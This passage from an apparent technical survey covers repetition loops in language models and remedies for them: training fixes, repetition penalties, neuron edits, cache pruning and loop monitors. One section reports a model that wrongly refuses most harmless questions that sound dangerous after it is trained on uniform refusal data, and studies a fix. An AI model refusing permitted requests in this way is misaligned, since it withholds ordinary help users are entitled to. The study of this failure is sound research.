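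Liquid AI's method, final token preference optimization, builds its preference pairs at the point where a loop begins. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues applied it to Qwen3.5 4B with 20,000 pairs in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026). On 400 test prompts, Liquid AI's loop detector flagged 181 outputs before training and none after it, but 113 of the 181 still reached the token limit before finishing.

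That result also depended on stopping the training early. A full pass over the pairs left loops in about 6% of outputs and sharply lowered six of seven benchmark scores. On Gemma 4 E4B, the procedure yielded only 2,080 pairs and produced no net improvement.

### Repeated documents in the training data

Repeated training documents can make a model worse even if its output never loops. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiment, 90% of the tokens came from text used once and 10% from a small set of text used many times. When that set was 0.1% of the data and appeared 100 times, an 800-million-parameter model did about as well as one half its size. Far fewer or far more repeats did much less damage.

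Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, measured the same effect as wasted computation. They trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters, again with 10% of tokens coming from repeated documents. For each model, they estimated how much compute a model trained without repeats would need to reach the same loss $L$:

$$\text{compute-equivalent gain}=\frac{C^*(L)}{C_{\text{actual}}}$$

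At the worst number of repeats, the largest model had a gain of 0.67, so repetition wasted about a third of its compute. The smallest model wasted 19%. The worst-case increase in loss was only 1.0% to 4.2% across the experiments, but loss falls so slowly with more compute that closing a small gap takes a lot of it.

An intermediate number of repeats does the most harm, probably because the model sees the documents often enough to memorize them and there are enough of them to use up much of its capacity. The total amount of repeated text is fixed, so more repeats mean fewer documents. A large set seen a few times is almost as useful as new text, while a tiny set seen thousands of times takes little capacity to memorize. Hernandez and colleagues suspected that memorization was using up capacity because the damage peaked at about the point where the models' error on the repeated text approached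 zero.

Chudnovsky and colleagues found the same peak in linear regression, so it does not require a language model. Their learner sees only some of the inputs that determine the answer, so from its point of view every example contains an error. Errors in different examples partly cancel out, but copies of one example all contain the same error. If each error has variance $\sigma^2$, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{sum over }r\text{ different examples})=r\sigma^2,\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\text{sum over }r\text{ copies})=r^2\sigma^2$$

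With 100 copies of one example, the variance of the error is 100 times as large as with 100 different examples, and the model can fit the repeated error as if it were a real pattern. When there are very few distinct examples, the distortion affects only a small part of what the model learns, so the harm declines again.

The number of repeats that did the most harm fell from about 1,400 in the smallest model to 155 in the largest, roughly in inverse proportion to model size. This trend cannot continue indefinitely, because above about 60 billion parameters the fitted formula gives fewer than one repeat. The researchers do not treat the formula as an exact prediction for very large models.

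Removing duplicate documents saves compute, but it may not reduce loops. Hernandez and colleagues tested how well models copy by giving them a paragraph repeated 11 times. When 3% of the training tokens came from repeats, at the most harmful repeat count, the model copied as badly as one with a third of its parameters, while its general performance matched that of a model at most 15% smaller. Its induction heads had also weakened disproportionately. A model trained without duplicates should therefore copy better, which could help sustain a loop once it starts. Li and colleagues found, however, that repetition within a document makes a model's output more repetitive.

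### Uniform refusals in safety data

Safety training data can be repetitive even when the harmful requests in it vary widely, because the refusals that developers pair with them often use the same few phrases. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, compared responses in three safety datasets with ordinary responses and found the safety responses more repetitive. Distinct two-word sequences made up 4.8%, 10.3% and 15.2% of all two-word sequences in the safety datasets, compared with 20.5% in the ordinary data.

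Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on mixtures containing different shares of safety data. They tested it on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "smash" an exam. The model wrongly refused 63% of them with no safety data in the mixture, 84% with 40% safety data, and 97% with only safety data. The researchers argue that the model memorizes the standard refusal and applies it too widely.

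This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it, because more safety examples might increase refusals even if every refusal had different wording. The high rate without safety data also shows that something else caused many of the refusals. A better test would keep the share of safety data fixed and vary only the wording.

One remedy changes the training loss but not the data. It discourages the middle layers from concentrating most of their variation in a few directions, a pattern seen in models trained on more safety data. False refusals fell by 35 percentage points, and the model still rejected 98% of unsafe prompts.

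### Repetition penalties

A repetition penalty needs no training. The original version, in *CTRL* (2019), divides the score of every token already used by a constant $\theta$, with a recommended value of about 1.2. This has the wrong effect on negative scores, because dividing −2 by 1.2 gives −1.67, which makes the token more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the version that corrects this:

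$$u_i'=\begin{cases}u_i/\theta & \text{if } u_i>0\\ \theta u_i & \text{if } u_i<0\end{cases}$$

Suppose three candidate tokens have scores of 6, 5.2 and 4, and only the first has already appeared. Their probabilities are about 63%, 28% and 9%. A repetition penalty of 1.2 divides the first score by 1.2, which lowers it to 5, and the probabilities become 39%, 47% and 14%. Greedy decoding now chooses the second token.

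The strength of this penalty depends on where zero falls on the score scale, which is arbitrary. Adding 10 to all three scores leaves the original probabilities unchanged, but the penalty now lowers the first score from 16 to 13.3, and its token ends up with a probability of 11% instead of 39%. *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties* (2026) examines this problem and the damage such penalties do to code and structured data. Penalties that subtract from the score avoid the dependence on zero. OpenAI's API offers two: a frequency penalty that grows with each use of a token, and a presence penalty that applies once.

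Neither kind of penalty distinguishes a loop from repetition that the task requires. Lazaridis and colleagues asked Gemma 4 E4B to write a long Rust program 30 times. All 30 outputs were sound with a penalty of 1.15, but at least 20 were corrupted with 1.30. Instead of repeating the standard command "writeln!", the model wrote the nonexistent "writable!". The stronger penalty also garbled refusals, turning "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus". The largest Gemma 4 model wrote sound programs even at 1.30, so a setting that is safe for one model may corrupt another's output.

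In the byte model, frequency and presence penalties had no effect on loops. Almost every common byte appears within a few steps, so the penalties penalize nearly all the likely choices at once. Zhang and colleagues also tried a rule that blocked repeated sequences of bytes. It intervened on 41% of decoding steps, because ordinary English and code repeat short sequences constantly. On one science benchmark, the rule raised accuracy from 48.0% to 60.6% when the model reasoned first, but lowered it from 60.6% to 53.0% when it did not.

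*LZ Penalty* (2025) reports that leading chat models largely no longer need a repetition penalty, even under greedy decoding. That claim fits ordinary chat better than the long outputs of reasoning models, which often still loop.

### Changing a few neurons

Lazaridis and colleagues also tried to remove loops by editing a model's weights. Gemma 4 models often get stuck when writing long lists. When asked to list all 88 constellations, the smallest model, E2B, gave mostly correct answers up to the 47th entry and then wrote "Volans" for the remaining 41.

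The researchers estimated which neurons supported a loop and tested changes to the strongest candidates. In E2B, reversing the effect of a single neuron eliminated all 13 loops in 128 outputs, but they had used the same prompts to choose the neuron. On 96 new outputs, loops fell only from six to four, because the edit prevented five and caused three new ones. Fewer answers also ended on their own. Editing two neurons reduced the loops to one, but the model then left more items out of its lists.

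Edits worked better in two of the other models. In new outputs, changing three neurons in E4B reduced loops from 18 to 2 in 96 outputs, and changing 1,062 neurons in the 31-billion-parameter model reduced them from 13 to 3. Across all four models, loops fell from 46 to 12 in 384 outputs. All the loops came from reworded versions of four prompts the researchers had already used, so the result may not extend to other tasks.

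The chosen edits clearly outperformed random edits of the same size in E4B, and in the 31-billion-parameter model when it reasoned first. In the 26-billion-parameter model, the chosen edit did no better than random ones. The neuron rankings also changed greatly from one loop to another, even for the same prompt. These results show that a few components can influence looping, but they do not identify a general loop circuit.

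Longer outputs show the limits of this approach more clearly. The table gives the results for the two larger models on three difficult lists, with 48 runs in each row:

| Model | Change | Looped until the limit | Kept correcting itself until the limit | Ended on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31B | None | 26 | 6 | 16 |
| 31B | Penalty of 1.15 | 13 | 17 | 18 |
| 31B | Neuron edit | 12 | 26 | 10 |
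| 31B | Both | 7 | 19 | 22 |
| 26B | None | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| 26B | Penalty of 1.15 | 13 | 6 | 29 |
| 26B | Edit | 10 | 29 | 9 |
| 26B | Both | 14 | 2 | 32 |

The edits reduced loops in both models, but the models kept correcting themselves in new words, so fewer runs ended on their own. A model that cannot recall an episode title still has no correct answer to write when the loop is removed. The mild penalty was more useful, especially in the 26-billion-parameter model, although a run that ends can still give a wrong answer.

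### Removing repeated text from stored attention data

While a model writes, it stores the attention keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. Once a loop begins, the cache fills with near-identical entries. Some programs save memory by keeping only the entries that receive the most attention. During a loop, this rule can preserve the repeated text and discard everything else.

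In *LoopGuard*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proposed deleting the repeated entries instead. Their program monitors the last 256 tokens for low variety, high compressibility and a run of very confident predictions. When at least two of these signs appear and the repetition persists, it keeps the first 32 tokens to preserve the start of the instructions, along with a thin sample of older text and some recent text without the repeated part.

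They tested LoopGuard on prompts designed to cause loops:

| Model | Task | Loops with the full cache | Loops with LoopGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | Extracting structured data | 100% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Extracting structured data | 100% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Repeated self-correction | 93.5% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Repeated self-correction | 94.7% | 2.3% |

These results support the idea that repeated text in the context sustains a loop. LoopGuard changes what the model can attend to, whereas Duan and colleagues only observed attention during loops. Timing also mattered, since pruning the cache continuously, without waiting for signs of a loop, still left loops in 79.8% of outputs.

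However, LoopGuard does not remove whatever starts the loop. It intervened almost five times per output on average, which suggests that the models kept returning to repetition. The benefit may also be smaller than it appears in the table, because the researchers counted loops using the same thresholds for variety and compressibility that trigger LoopGuard. These measures also do not show whether the final answer was correct. LoopGuard did not reduce accuracy on a separate test of answering questions from long documents, where it scored 53.6, compared with 50.5 for the full cache.

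Deleting context is riskier for agents, which may repeat a tool call once its record is gone. A version of LoopGuard for agents would therefore need to keep at least one copy of each action and its result.

### What different monitors can catch

The simplest monitor counts repeated phrases. It takes little compute and can run while the model writes, but it detects a loop only after the wording has repeated, and it misses loops in which the model returns to the same ideas in new words. In one test of an earlier byte model, 34 of 198 answers ran to the length limit. About half of these repeated the same text, while in the rest the model kept reconsidering the problem with almost no repeated wording. Xu, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that LoopGuard also misses loops that don't repeat wording.

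A language model that reads the output can check for repeated meaning as well as repeated words, but this takes more compute than matching words alone. A monitor of internal states, such as Duan and colleagues' CUSUM monitor, can warn before the wording repeats.

Lazaridis and colleagues provide a rare comparison of error rates. Human reviewers classified 81 outputs, without knowing what the detectors had found, and judged 44 of them repetitive. The table compares three methods on these outputs and adds the CUSUM monitor, whose figures come from different tests:

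| Monitor | What it looks for | Earliest warning | Loops caught | False alarms on normal outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid AI's detector | Repeated stretches of text | After the text repeats | 26 of 44 | 1 of 37 |
| Detector by Lazaridis and colleagues | Repeated phrases and list entries | After the text repeats | 36 of 44 | 5 of 37 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as a reader | Repetition as a person would judge it | After reading the output | 39 of 44 | 1 of 37 |
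| CUSUM monitor | Internal states that resemble a loop | Before the wording repeats | 64% to 76% | 24% to 34% |

(The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are inferred from the published totals.) It did best overall, but the test covered repetitive text, not reasoning that makes no progress. A model could keep revising an answer without producing text that a reader would call a loop.

Liquid AI's phrase detector missed lists whose entries had become identical apart from their numbers. The other phrase detector caught more of these lists, but it sometimes flagged a model's orderly check of its own answer as a collapsed list. Both missed some long blocks of repeated text.

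If only 5% of outputs looped and the error rates stayed the same, about half of the alarms from Liquid AI's detector would be correct, and about a quarter of the other detector's. These estimates are rough because the sample was small and was chosen to include many outputs that the detectors had flagged.

The safeguards known to be in use are fairly simple. OpenAI has filtered repeated input and limited the duration of long requests, and OpenHands checks for identical agent actions. Zhang and colleagues set separate length limits for their byte model's reasoning and its answer, and force it to stop after 1,024 consecutive steps of repetition.

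Such safeguards can recover some answers, but only those the model can find. On the science benchmark, three versions of the byte model's safeguards left fewer questions without a usable answer, but the model still got 120 of 198 questions right with each version, compared with 170 for the original Qwen model.
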